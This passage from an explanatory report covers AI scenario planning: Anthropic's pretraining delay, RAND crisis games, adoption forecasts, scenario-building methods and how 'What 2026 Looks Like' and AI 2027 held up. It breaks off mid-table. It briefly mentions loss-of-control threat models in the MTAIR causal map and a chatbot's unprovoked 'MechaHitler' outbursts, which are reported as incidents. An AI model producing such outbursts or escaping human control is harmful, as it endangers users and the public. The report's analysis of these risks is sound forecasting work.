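| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

A 14-day wait can cause more than 14 days of delay because it recurs with each AI model. But the total delay is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped slowing down would gain "an extra year or two" for safety research, but even the 60-day wait provides only about four months. Both sets of estimates come from the same model, so their agreement adds little confidence.

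Outsiders cannot easily confirm that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay happened. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips to the next stage of work. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, but also that the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

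Investors' reaction is equally hard to interpret. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But index funds had to buy the shares that day because a major index was adding them.

Amodei mainly hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic, which he calls a "race to the top". He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to give outside evaluators access. But Zvi reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has fully kept its promise, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

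Chinese developers might react differently from American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not build on American work. They train on the outputs of American models and adopt techniques that American companies have shown to work. If American companies held back each release for another six months, Chinese companies would have older models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would reduce the American lead more.

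Lifland is less hopeful about slowing down without China. He thinks developers need many years to make superintelligent AI safe, far longer than the American lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. ChinaTalk could be right that the United States would stay ahead even if Lifland is right that its lead is too short.

### Crisis games

Planners can also put people in an invented crisis and watch what they decide. RAND does this in a series called *Infinite Potential*, and its report on economic and social disruption covers 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026. Each typically had 10 to 16 players and lasted two hours. The players included former officials, business and civil-society leaders, and AI policy experts from the United States, Europe and Asia.

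RAND staff present a plausible crisis and ask players to work out what it means and how to respond. Note-takers record the discussion on a standard template. An AI tool then combines the notes, and staff check the result.

Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace workers faster than retraining or unemployment programmes could help them. They expected income tax revenue to shrink just as governments needed to spend more. They also worried that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist oversight. Players found no easy answer to competition with China, because adopting AI quickly could cause unrest at home and adopting it slowly could mean falling behind abroad. RAND recommends that governments authorise emergency spending in advance.

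RAND has also published findings from 26 games with five scenarios, including a cyber crisis and energy problems in Europe and on the Korean peninsula. Another RAND report covers 17 games held in Europe or about it. The dates and some of the scenarios overlap, so adding the three totals could count some games more than once.

In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI, teams play governments and AI companies and choose policies and research priorities over several rounds. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. Players often negotiated international agreements but struggled to make them last. Cybersecurity was repeatedly critical, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

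An agreement in 20 of 26 games would not mean that real governments had a 77 per cent chance of reaching one, because the players are not a random sample of future leaders and face no voters or shareholders afterwards. The games' designers also choose the crisis. Every Infinite Potential game starts with AGI advancing faster than governance, so it is unsurprising that players find existing institutions too slow. Running more games with the same scenario would show more precisely how people play it, but not how often such a crisis will occur.

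A game can still reveal a problem that planners have missed, and they can then check it in other ways. For example, a finance ministry can calculate how much revenue it would lose if wages fell by a tenth while company profits rose, whether or not it trusts RAND's players.

### How quickly will people adopt AI?

RAND's players feared that AGI would displace workers faster than governments could respond. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue instead that AI will probably transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, even if its abilities improve quickly. Firms first have to reorganise their work, regulators have to approve new uses, and workers or voters may resist.

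People who expect rapid adoption reply that electricity could not help a factory owner redesign the factory. As Sarma and colleagues describe this argument, a sufficiently capable AI could learn each organisation's procedures, adapt to them and solve many of the problems that delay its own use. Competition between companies and between countries would add pressure to adopt it. The two sides disagree mainly about how many of the obstacles AI can remove.

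The number of AI users is growing fast. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* puts the company's total at 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, compared with more than 800 million for ChatGPT in October 2025. Amodei wrote in June that AI already produced most of the code at major AI companies, although four years earlier it could barely write a coherent line.

Evidence about the wider economy is weaker and older. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of Denmark that found little effect on the labour market up to early 2024. They also cite a METR experiment in which experienced programmers were 19 per cent slower with AI tools from early 2025 but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Today's agents are far more capable, so neither result is much evidence of their effects. The programmers' mistake does show why companies' own reports of time saved need checking.

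Small early effects on productivity would not settle whether AI will eventually have a large effect or a small one. Firms often have to spend money on training and reorganisation before a new technology pays off, so productivity can stagnate or fall before it rises. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

Project Glasswing provides more recent evidence for both sides. Mythos found flaws faster than people could check, report and repair them, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But many partners also used Mythos to write the repairs, which reduced the delay. Hospitals still had to decide when to take their systems offline to install them.

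Regulation also causes delays. Amodei writes that drug candidates typically take seven to eight years to pass through American or European regulation. He suggests that regulators decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI simulations in place of some experiments. If they did, drugs could reach patients years earlier with the same AI.

Public opposition to AI may focus on something other than its most important effects. Amodei thinks hostility to data centres largely expresses wider economic anxiety about AI. If he is right, companies that pay for the extra electricity, as Anthropic has promised to do, may still face protests from people who fear for their jobs.

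### Uncertainty about rivals

Governments deciding how quickly to adopt AI, or whether to restrict it, also want to know what their rivals have. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues in *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that they will not find out reliably, however much they spend on intelligence. His argument has several steps:

1. Even experts disagree about what current AI can do, and some research is secret. New algorithms can reduce the computing power a system needs, so counting a rival's chips does not reveal its abilities.
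2. As AI makes research cheaper, developers will try more unfamiliar designs, which makes sudden advances more likely.
3. A government cannot be sure what its rival has stolen. In 2023 Americans discovered that a Chinese hacking operation, Volt Typhoon, had been inside critical infrastructure for years.
4. Secrecy also prevents a government's own analysts from knowing everything their side knows.
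5. New surveillance tools might suddenly reveal a rival's secrets, or new AI might create fresh ones, so governments cannot predict how uncertain they will be later.

Drexler adds that governments can interpret the same action differently. For example, one may see a secret research programme as a sensible precaution, while another may see it as preparation for an attack.

Mythos supports part of his argument. Anthropic was already withholding the model in February but did not announce it until April, so rivals who judged the company by its public products would have underestimated it for about two months. ChinaTalk's estimate of a six- to seven-month gap may have a similar weakness if it leaves out unreleased systems on either side.

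Drexler concludes that no country can be confident of winning an AI arms race, and that all should therefore prefer cooperation. He also thinks certainty could be more dangerous than doubt, because a nuclear power that became convinced it was about to lose might attack while it still could. He recommends arrangements that let countries verify limits on each other's weapons without revealing how the weapons work.

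Some uncertainty is easier to reduce than Drexler's argument suggests. Outside evaluators can inspect a company's work, and the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But both depend on people being willing to share what they know, and neither would expose a secret military programme.

The step from uncertainty to cooperation is the weakest part of the argument. A government that cannot tell whether its rival is six months behind or six months ahead has a reason to negotiate inspections, but it also has a reason to assume the worst and build faster. In the earlier example of two companies, each slowed only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. Doubt about a rival's abilities does not by itself make the rival seem more likely to slow, but inspections that both sides trust could.

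## What happens when many uncertainties are combined into one scenario?

The college's table has four cells because it varies only two factors, the software's ability and the tax authority's rule. Adding the order of inventions, the supply of chips and a race between governments would make the table much bigger, because each new factor multiplies the number of cells. Nobody can write a story for every cell, so planners discard most of them, and how they choose which to keep matters a lot.

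### How quickly the number grows

A planner counts the possible scenarios by multiplying the number of values each factor can take. Convergence Analysis combines three outlooks for AGI (in about five years, in about twenty, or business as usual) with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe, which gives nine scenarios. A planner can think through nine scenarios one at a time, but Convergence Analysis estimates that this approach works only up to about four to six factors.

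Hua and Belfield (2023), in *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under AI Development Scenarios*, reached that limit. Their factors include the main input to AI progress, the speed of that progress, the systems' capability and the number of developers, each with three possible values. A fifth factor, which covers whether the developers are companies or states and whether they compete or cooperate, has six. Together, these five factors give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations.

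*Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) uses 14 factors, ranging from the design of the AI to the international bodies that exist when it arrives. The factors have 47 possible values in total, which combine into 15,116,544 scenarios. An analyst who spent one minute on each scenario during normal office hours would need about 120 years to get through them all.

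### What planners miss by judging each factor separately

Hua and Belfield asked how each factor alone would affect competition law, which spared them from assessing 486 futures. An earlier summary of their work, Verfassungsblog's *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (2022), gives examples. If one developer dominates the market, regulators should find it easier to prove market power and so to enforce the law. Enforcement becomes harder if the developer is a state, because it may be able to claim sovereign immunity.

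Both judgements are reasonable with everything else held equal, but we can't simply add them together. If the dominant developer is a state that can claim immunity, easy proof of market power doesn't help, because the case never reaches that question. Convergence Analysis gives another example. Most people worried about AI would rather have AGI in twenty years than in five, but if making AI safe turns out to be easy, they might want its benefits sooner.

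Likewise, in the college's table, the signature rule matters much more once software can close accounts without human help, so a planner who studied the rule by itself today might wrongly dismiss it.

Judging factors separately can still show which ones matter at all, and it takes far fewer judgements than 486 scenarios would. A regulator with one narrow question may not need more.

### Morphological analysis, step by step

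Morphological analysis keeps the combinations but removes those that make no sense. Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, used it to build ten scenarios for the Earth a thousand years from now. Applied to a smaller problem, the method goes as follows:

1. State the question and choose the factors. Suppose a foreign ministry wants to know how the United States and China will handle advanced AI. It picks three yes-or-no factors: whether AI automates AI research, whether the two governments run large rival projects, and whether the major powers sign a binding safety agreement.
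2. List every combination. Three factors with two values each give eight.
3. Compare the values two at a time and mark the pairs that cannot go together. There are 12 pairs. The ministry decides that governments would not start rival projects without automated research, and that they would not run rival projects while bound by an agreement.
4. Delete every combination that contains a marked pair, and write stories from the rest.

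| Automated research | Rival state projects | Binding agreement | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Delete: rivals would not sign |
| Yes | Yes | No | Keep |
| Yes | No | Yes | Keep |
| Yes | No | No | Keep |
| No | Yes | Yes | Delete for both reasons |
| No | Yes | No | Delete: no reason for rivalry |
| No | No | Yes | Keep |
| No | No | No | Keep |

Two judgements about pairs of values removed three of the eight futures. Judging pairs saves much more work in large problems, because the number of pairs grows far more slowly than the number of combinations. Kilian and colleagues' 47 values form 15 million combinations but only about a thousand pairs.

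The ministry's judgements could be wrong, however. Governments might start rival projects before AI automates research, because they expect that it will. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties while still building weapons against each other. If the ministry changed its mind on both points, it would have to consider all eight futures again.

The ministry's first judgement comes from a real exercise by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. Its staff cut an initial list of 25 factors to nine yes-or-no factors, which allow 512 combinations. They ruled out pairs and triplets of outcomes that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the remaining combinations into about ten scenarios.

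Triplets matter because three values can be incompatible even when any two are compatible. For example, the staff assumed that without an international agreement coordinating development, one developer could not be a year ahead of everyone else while the American lead over China was narrow.

The staff excluded some futures for reasons that had little to do with consistency. They left out those in which anyone can download powerful AI models and no large-scale misuse follows, which they considered plausible but less relevant to policy. With nine yes-or-no factors, any one pair of values appears in a quarter of the combinations, so this decision alone covers 128 of the 512. A government that used the remaining futures to decide whether to restrict downloadable models would find none in which powerful models were freely available without large-scale misuse.

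The staff also dropped job losses as a separate factor because they thought losses would depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. Anyone who expects firms to adopt AI slowly would disagree, and the college would lose the factor it cares about most.

### How Britain went from 32 combinations to five

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) used a similar method in 2023, with advice from more than 70 experts. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) sets out each stage, so readers can see where the method required judgement.

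| Stage | What was left | What people had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Research and workshops | 27 uncertainties | Which factors might matter |
| Grouping | 5 critical uncertainties: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics | Which factors belong together |
| Two extreme outcomes for each | 32 combinations | How far each factor could move by 2030 |
| Comparing every outcome with every other | 13 combinations | Which outcomes could not plausibly occur together |
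| Expert vote | 5 scenarios | Which futures were diverse and interesting enough |

GO-Science called its two-way axes unrealistically simple but needed them to reduce the scenarios to a manageable number. It added detail back at the end by scoring each scenario from 1 to 5 on every axis and writing the full stories.

Grouping uncertainties can hide an important difference. The 2023 exercise treated the effect of AI on jobs as part of how much people use it. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) separated the two after comments from reviewers, because widespread use can either replace workers or help them.

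The last two stages removed more than the obviously impossible combinations. Half of the 32 had high global cooperation, but none of the final five scenarios scores above 3 out of 5 for it, partly because GO-Science wanted difficult futures for testing policies. It therefore excluded largely favourable ones and assumed no new action by the British government. Because experts voted for diverse and interesting scenarios, how often low cooperation appears among the five is not evidence of how likely it is.

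The 2026 version has six uncertainties, each on a five-point scale. That allows 15,625 combinations, and GO-Science again published five scenarios. They generally assume that more capable AI will lead to more adoption, although GO-Science acknowledges that legal, organisational and cultural barriers could keep adoption low. A hospital or college facing such barriers would have to write its own variant.

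### Expert clusters and causal maps

Kilian and colleagues reduced their 15 million combinations to four scenarios by asking experts in government and business about the likelihood and impact of different outcomes, then using a computer to find the combinations that best represented clusters of answers. As Convergence Analysis points out, the four scenarios can predict the future only as well as the experts could. They are also likely to leave out futures that few experts expected, which is a serious gap in a field where specialists have often been surprised.

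Clarke and colleagues' *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) instead maps causes. The map has 26 main factors, most with smaller factors beneath them, and arrows show which ones influence which. The factors include the routes to human-level AI, how fast it might improve itself, the effect of safety research, and the ways people could lose control. The software version accepts probability estimates, so a user can change one factor and see how that affects the chance of catastrophe.

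A map like this needs far fewer judgements than a full list of futures. If each of the 26 factors had two possible values, there would be about 67 million combinations. But if each factor depended directly on only three others, a planner would need eight probabilities per factor, one for each combination of those three factors' values, and at most 208 in total.

The causal map is also useful to a government that wants to know what its own actions would achieve. In cross-impact analysis, another common method, experts estimate how likely each event is by itself and how likely it is if each of the others occurs. According to *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), this method reveals correlations between events, while a causal map shows how they influence each other. If strict safety laws and serious AI accidents tend to occur in the same futures, for example, a government can't tell from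 that correlation alone whether accidents lead to laws or laws fail to prevent accidents.

However, Convergence Analysis calls causal mapping fragile because people have to get so much right at the start, and notes that safety engineers have moved away from simple chains of cause and effect. A diagram whose arrows all point towards a final catastrophe also cannot easily represent the loops in the AI transition, such as AI that improves AI research and companies that react to each other's predictions. Readers get a probability rather than a story, and managers may find it harder to imagine themselves in a diagram.

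### Why detail persuades

Writers usually turn each surviving combination into a story, and every added event makes the story less likely. Suppose a consultant gives the college a ten-step account of how its graduates will lose their jobs. A company releases a reliable accounting agent, insurers agree to cover its mistakes, a large bank accepts its accounts, the tax authority drops the signature rule, and so on until the last local firm dismisses its bookkeepers. If each step has an 80 per cent chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent.

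A listener who hears ten likely events in a row may conclude that the whole story is likely. But for the story to have an even chance, each step would need a probability of about 93 per cent.

The probability of each step has to be estimated given that the earlier ones have happened. The tax authority might have only a 40 per cent chance of dropping its rule in general, but an 80 per cent chance once insurers and banks trust the software. Multiplying the general probabilities would make the scenario look far less likely than it is. Small errors also compound over a long chain. If each of ten steps has a 90 per cent chance instead of 80, the whole scenario has a 35 per cent chance instead of 11.

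The 11 per cent also covers only this exact route. Bookkeepers could lose their jobs even if insurers play no part, so the overall chance of that outcome may be much higher. The college should not dismiss the outcome just because one route to it is improbable.

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1982 that even professionals can misjudge how likely a combination of events is. They questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts and many with experience of using scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent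 for both events.

An invasion followed by a suspension cannot be more likely than a suspension for any reason. Psychologists call the mistake of judging otherwise the conjunction fallacy. Students made it too, giving a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake a 3.1 per cent chance and a deadly flood somewhere in North America only 2.2 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge how well a cause would explain an effect, and let that influence their estimate of the chance that both occur.

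Separate groups answered the two questions, so nobody could have read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion". But the mention of Poland may have reminded one group of a plausible cause of a suspension that the other group had overlooked, which would be a good reason to give a higher estimate. In that case, the group asked only about a suspension gave too low an estimate because it had not thought of that cause. Scenarios can help people think of causes they would otherwise miss, though they can also lead people to judge a detailed story more likely than one of its parts.

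People's answers also depend heavily on how a question is worded. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked "how many of 100 men" instead, 25 per cent did. The proportion fell to 11 per cent when students also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins discusses the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that many such biases disappear when questions are worded this way. The college could therefore ask its consultant to imagine 100 futures and estimate in how many the insurers agree, and in how many of those the bank follows.

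People also make the opposite mistake with plans. They underestimate the chance of failure because each step seems likely to work and each way of failing seems remote. If a safety plan has ten parts, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 40 per cent.

### What scenario exercises did to experts' judgement

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who tested political experts' predictions for about twenty years, also tested the effect of working through scenarios. In one exercise, experts imagined Canada breaking up, with Quebec seceding, the Maritime provinces clinging to Ontario, and Alberta considering joining the United States. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's account at Econlib (2006), such exercises led people to assign higher probabilities to events that then did not happen.

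Tetlock divided experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and doubt their own conclusions. Foxes usually predict better, partly because they are more willing to change their minds. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, when a result surprised them, foxes revised their beliefs by about 59 per cent of the amount probability theory required, and hedgehogs by only 19 per cent. In the scenario exercises, that openness was a disadvantage. Foxes who specialised in the subject were the most misled, while hedgehogs dismissed the strange hypotheticals and were more accurate.

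For example, an expert might give secession from Canada a 20 per cent chance, then consider five ways it could occur and judge each about 8 per cent likely. If only one of the five can happen, their probabilities add up to a 40 per cent chance of secession, although the expert has learned nothing new. The expert could catch the error by checking that the probabilities of all possible outcomes, including "no secession", add up to 100 per cent.

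Caplan concludes that scenario consultants are overconfident about their method. But Tetlock's experiments tested probability estimates, whereas many planners use scenarios to improve decisions and attach no probabilities to them. Scenario exercises seem to make imagined changes look more likely, which makes estimates worse unless people had underestimated those changes. Canada stayed together, so higher estimates of a breakup were less accurate. In 2022, however, superforecasters underestimated the chance of the AI benchmark results that followed, and an exercise that made those results easier to imagine might have improved their estimates.

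### Why an unlikely story can still be useful

Supporters of detailed scenarios reply that assumptions are hard to see in a vague account. Sarma and colleagues describe this argument in the debate over *AI 2027*, whose detail lets critics point to the exact step they reject. One reader may accept that AI will soon write nearly all software but doubt that it can choose good research problems. Another may accept both but expect governments to intervene. If *AI 2027* had said only that "AI progress may accelerate", neither reader could have said where they disagreed, and no later test could have helped settle the disagreement. Critics of detailed scenarios say that a scenario can be implausible as a whole even when each step is plausible. Both sides can be right, because a scenario can show clearly what its authors assume and still predict the future poorly.

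Sarma and colleagues also compare AI scenarios with military contingency plans. Governments prepare for a war over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001, even if they think such events are unlikely, because the harm would be so great. Suppose a hospital group would lose €200 million if attackers broke its encryption before it could replace it, and spending €2 million now would halve that loss. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of such an attack is above 2 per cent, so the group doesn't need to know whether it is 5 per cent or 20.

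This argument applies only to the broad event, and a detailed story is just one version of that event. If the hospital's preparations work regardless of who attacks or which flaw they use, the hospital can count the chance of all such attacks. If the preparations help only when a particular criminal group exploits a particular flaw in 2028, it has to use the much smaller chance of that specific attack.

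### Detail against coverage

Each yes-or-no factor that a writer fixes halves the number of combinations a scenario covers. Five scenarios that each fix five factors cover five of 32 combinations. If each fixes ten, they cover five of 1,024. These fractions are not probabilities, because the combinations are not equally likely, but they show how quickly coverage shrinks. A vaguer scenario, such as "AI changes accounting", covers nearly every future but doesn't help the college with its building.

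Computers can ease the problem by doing more of the sorting. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, modelled conflict among six countries. Each of the 15 pairs of countries is either at war or at peace, which gives 32,768 combinations. Their program started from relations on 1 January 2021 and found eight narratives that were reachable within five events and met their criteria. These put five pairs at war, including all three that went to war by January 2026. A similar model of shipping included the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024.

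That result is promising, although the researchers wrote the rules after the events, so hindsight may have influenced them. People still have to decide which events the program may use, so it cannot find a future that depends on an event they left out. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) replaces the human experts with panels simulated by AI models. These panels choose the factors and score how strongly each outcome favours or hinders the others, and the researchers add random shocks to see which scenarios remain consistent. Planners could repeat this with little effort whenever conditions change, but models trained on human writing may share the blind spots of the experts they replace.

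Planners with limited time therefore have to choose which details are worth including even though each one narrows the range of futures a story covers. The college has good reason to specify the signature rule in each story, because the rule could change whether the college should build. Naming the first insurer to cover an AI bookkeeper would make the story more vivid but less probable, and would not change the college's decision.

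## How well have published AI scenarios held up?

A long, specific scenario is unlikely to come true as a whole, but readers can check it claim by claim. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has written two of the most specific AI scenarios, and enough time has passed to compare much of each with actual events. Governments and think tanks more often publish sets of shorter alternative scenarios, which are harder to grade because one of them usually resembles whatever happens.

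### One story or several?

Kokotajlo posted "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote the most plausible account of 2022 he could think of, treated it as settled, and went on to 2023. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) used the same method for a scenario that runs from April 2025 to the development of AI far more capable than people.

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) asked Kokotajlo what readers gain from a story. Kokotajlo accepts that telling a whole story means getting many things wrong. But writing out each step can show him that a future he had dismissed makes sense, or that it has a gap he cannot fill. It also led him to questions nobody was asking in 2021, such as what chatbots would say about their feelings once millions of people asked them.

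GO-Science assigns no likelihoods to its scenarios, and expects the real future to combine elements of several or to move from one to another. Kokotajlo and colleagues also call *AI 2027* one of many possible futures, but they write that their goal is "predictive accuracy", so it is fair to grade it strictly.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) graded 35 claims the scenario made about 2022 to 2024. Its yearly figures add up to 19 right, nine partly right or ambiguous, and seven wrong. The scenario was less accurate for later years, with seven of nine claims right for 2022, five of ten for 2023, and seven of 16 for 2024.

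The table combines those grades with Kokotajlo's own review in early 2026.

| Year in the essay | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | "The hype is building" | Too vague |
| 2023 | AI revenue repays training costs within about a year | Right |
| 2024 | The largest training run uses about 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Right |
| 2024 | Nobody trains substantially bigger models | Disputed |
| 2024 | The United States and China fight over chip restrictions | Right, but it happened in 2022 |
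| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | Wrong |
| 2024 | Hype fades and chatbots gain users more slowly | Wrong |
| 2025 | Developers get better answers by running models for longer, in teams that check each other's work | Right |
| 2025 | Good AI agents come from training language models on games | Right about the agents, wrong about the route |
| 2026 | AI assistants finally become useful | Right |
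| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots | Too low |
| 2026 | Political camps live on separate technology, each with its own AI and censorship | Wrong |

This is an impressive record for 2021, although neither review was very strict. The 2025 evaluation took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, and the grader changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. The other review was Kokotajlo's assessment of his own work.

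The two reviews also disagree. The 2025 evaluation lists the prediction that there would be no bigger models in 2024 among the most impressive, but Collier points out that companies did train some. Even the list of claims depends on who draws it up. An AI model the grader used as a check found two valid predictions the grader had missed.

Kokotajlo predicted AI agents but was wrong about how developers would build them. He expected developers to combine language models with the game-playing systems of the 2010s, and thought they would probably train agents on the board game Diplomacy. Developers instead trained agents on mathematics, coding and web research. A planner who waited for language models to master Diplomacy before preparing for agents would have been watching for the wrong sign.

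He also expected assistants to play video games with their users. He now thinks a quick calculation would have ruled this out, because processing video is expensive and the feature would bring in little money.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the first part of the story with what actually happened, and the group updated its grades in August.

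| Date in the story | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Agents can order food or add up a budget, but few people use them | Right |
| Mid-2025 | AI scores 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | Late: 74.5 per cent then, 81 per cent by the end of the year |
| June 2025 | An AI company is worth $500 billion | Four months late |
| Late 2025 | The leading company earns $18 billion a year | Right: about $20 billion |
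| Late 2025 | A public model has used 10^27 FLOP in training, 50 times as much as GPT-4 | Probably late, but companies keep the figures secret |
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind | Wrong: the gap between top American companies was zero to two months |
| Late 2025 | Chatbots no longer have extreme outbursts that users did not provoke | Disputed: users only partly provoked the "MechaHitler" incident |
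| Early 2026 | AI automates much of coding | Right |
| Mid-2026 | China begins to nationalise AI research | Wrong so far |
| Mid-2026 | China's best developer is about six months behind | Right: about seven months |
| Mid-2026 | The leading company can keep out cybercrime syndicates | Not yet |
| Late 2026 | Shares rise 30 per cent in the year, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | Due by 31 December |
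| Late 2026 | The job market for junior programmers is in "turmoil" | Too vague |

Other forecasters made similar mistakes about 2025. Respondents to a survey that year expected a score of 88 per cent on the same coding test by December and underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

In February the group also estimated that events were moving at roughly 65 per cent of the story's pace. It averaged across categories because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, and it did not want these to dominate. Averaging across individual predictions gives 75 per cent.

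One of the measures, METR's 80 per cent time horizon, was growing at 66 per cent of the pace shown on the graph the group first published. That graph contained an error, and the horizon was growing at 104 per cent of the pace the group's model actually implied.

By August the AI Futures Project put the overall pace at 70 to 90 per cent. Some of the increase may come from a change of method, because the group had dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the coding score it had missed.

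Readers can use the observed pace to redate the rest of the story. *AI 2027* reaches full coding automation at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, that would take 21 / 0.75 = 28 months, until about the middle of 2027. This calculation assumes the story is right in outline and wrong only about speed. If progress is about to stall, readers couldn't tell from the pace so far.

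In February the story looked too fast, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI speeds up research. But in November Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the story. Their own August forecasts had made this look very unlikely. On this point, a planner who had kept the original story would have been more accurate than one who replaced it with the group's later, more careful model.

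### What critics of AI 2027 got right

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment, found that the predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, and concluded that progress was about a month behind. One reader replied that August was about four months after the scenario's publication, so a month's delay meant progress was 20 to 25 per cent slower than predicted. Over two years, the same slowdown would produce a delay of six months or more.

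Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called *AI 2027* a work of fiction, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which summarises a Guardian article from January 2026. Malcolm Murray, a specialist in AI risk, argued that the scenario would require AI with far more practical skill in messy situations, and that real-world inertia would delay any complete change in society.

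METR's findings are evidence against the view that AI could not speed up AI research so soon. They do not refute Murray's view, because Anthropic's laboratory could be working twice as fast while most offices work much as they did last year. The story's claims about jobs would test his view better if they were specific enough to grade.

Part of the dispute came from the title. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later. Suppose someone gives AGI a 5 per cent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 12 per cent in 2029. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total passes 50 per cent. AGI in 2029 would then fit the forecast well, even though it came two years later than in the story.

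In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptic expected that at the end of 2027 AI would still not produce important scientific breakthroughs except by accident. A co-author of *AI 2027*, who had considered that scenario faster than about 80 per cent of possible futures, replied to the list and thought this more likely than not. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 13 months before the end of 2027. Both forecasters were too cautious, unless mathematics does not count as science or the credit belongs mostly to Levent Alpöge.

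### Technical claims did better than political ones

The 2025 evaluation found that Kokotajlo's technical claims were generally more accurate than his claims about society, and that he underestimated AI's abilities. *AI 2027* shows a similar pattern. The AI Futures Project says its biggest error was in forecasting public attention to AI, and the story's main political event for mid-2026, a national Chinese AI project, has not happened.

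In 2021 Kokotajlo could extend existing trends in model size and spending, and work out what developers would do next with a model that predicts text. He also extended a political trend, but it soon reversed. He had seen technology companies moderating speech in ways that favoured the left, and expected them to use AI to do more of it until conservatives built their own internet. Instead, companies moderated less, Elon Musk bought Twitter, and some technology leaders supported Donald Trump.

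The chip restrictions are an exception, since Kokotajlo expected that political conflict two years later than it came. Some of the gap between technical and political accuracy may also come from measurement, because a coding score leaves much less room for argument than an estimate of propaganda or public attention. Kokotajlo thinks AI propaganda could be as widespread as he predicted or almost negligible, since the people who run automated accounts do not publish their results. The *AI 2027* team suspects it chose a poor survey question for measuring public attention.

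Kokotajlo's worst error about industry was expecting many new chip factories. Seven opened between 2022 and 2024, but only three seemed able to make chips useful for AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. Collier suggests that people who expect fast AI progress tend to underestimate how long physical work takes. Kokotajlo disagrees, pointing out that he also expected no self-driving cars and underestimated how many people would use chatbots. But people can use chatbots without building anything, so the popularity of chatbots is weak evidence about factories. Given this record, the college has better reason to trust what a scenario says about what accounting software will do than about when the tax authority will respond.

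### What Britain changed between 2023 and 2026

GO-Science wrote its first set of scenarios quickly, for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and warned that parts might soon become dated. It rewrote all five for June 2026.

| | 2023 set | 2026 set |
|---|---|---|
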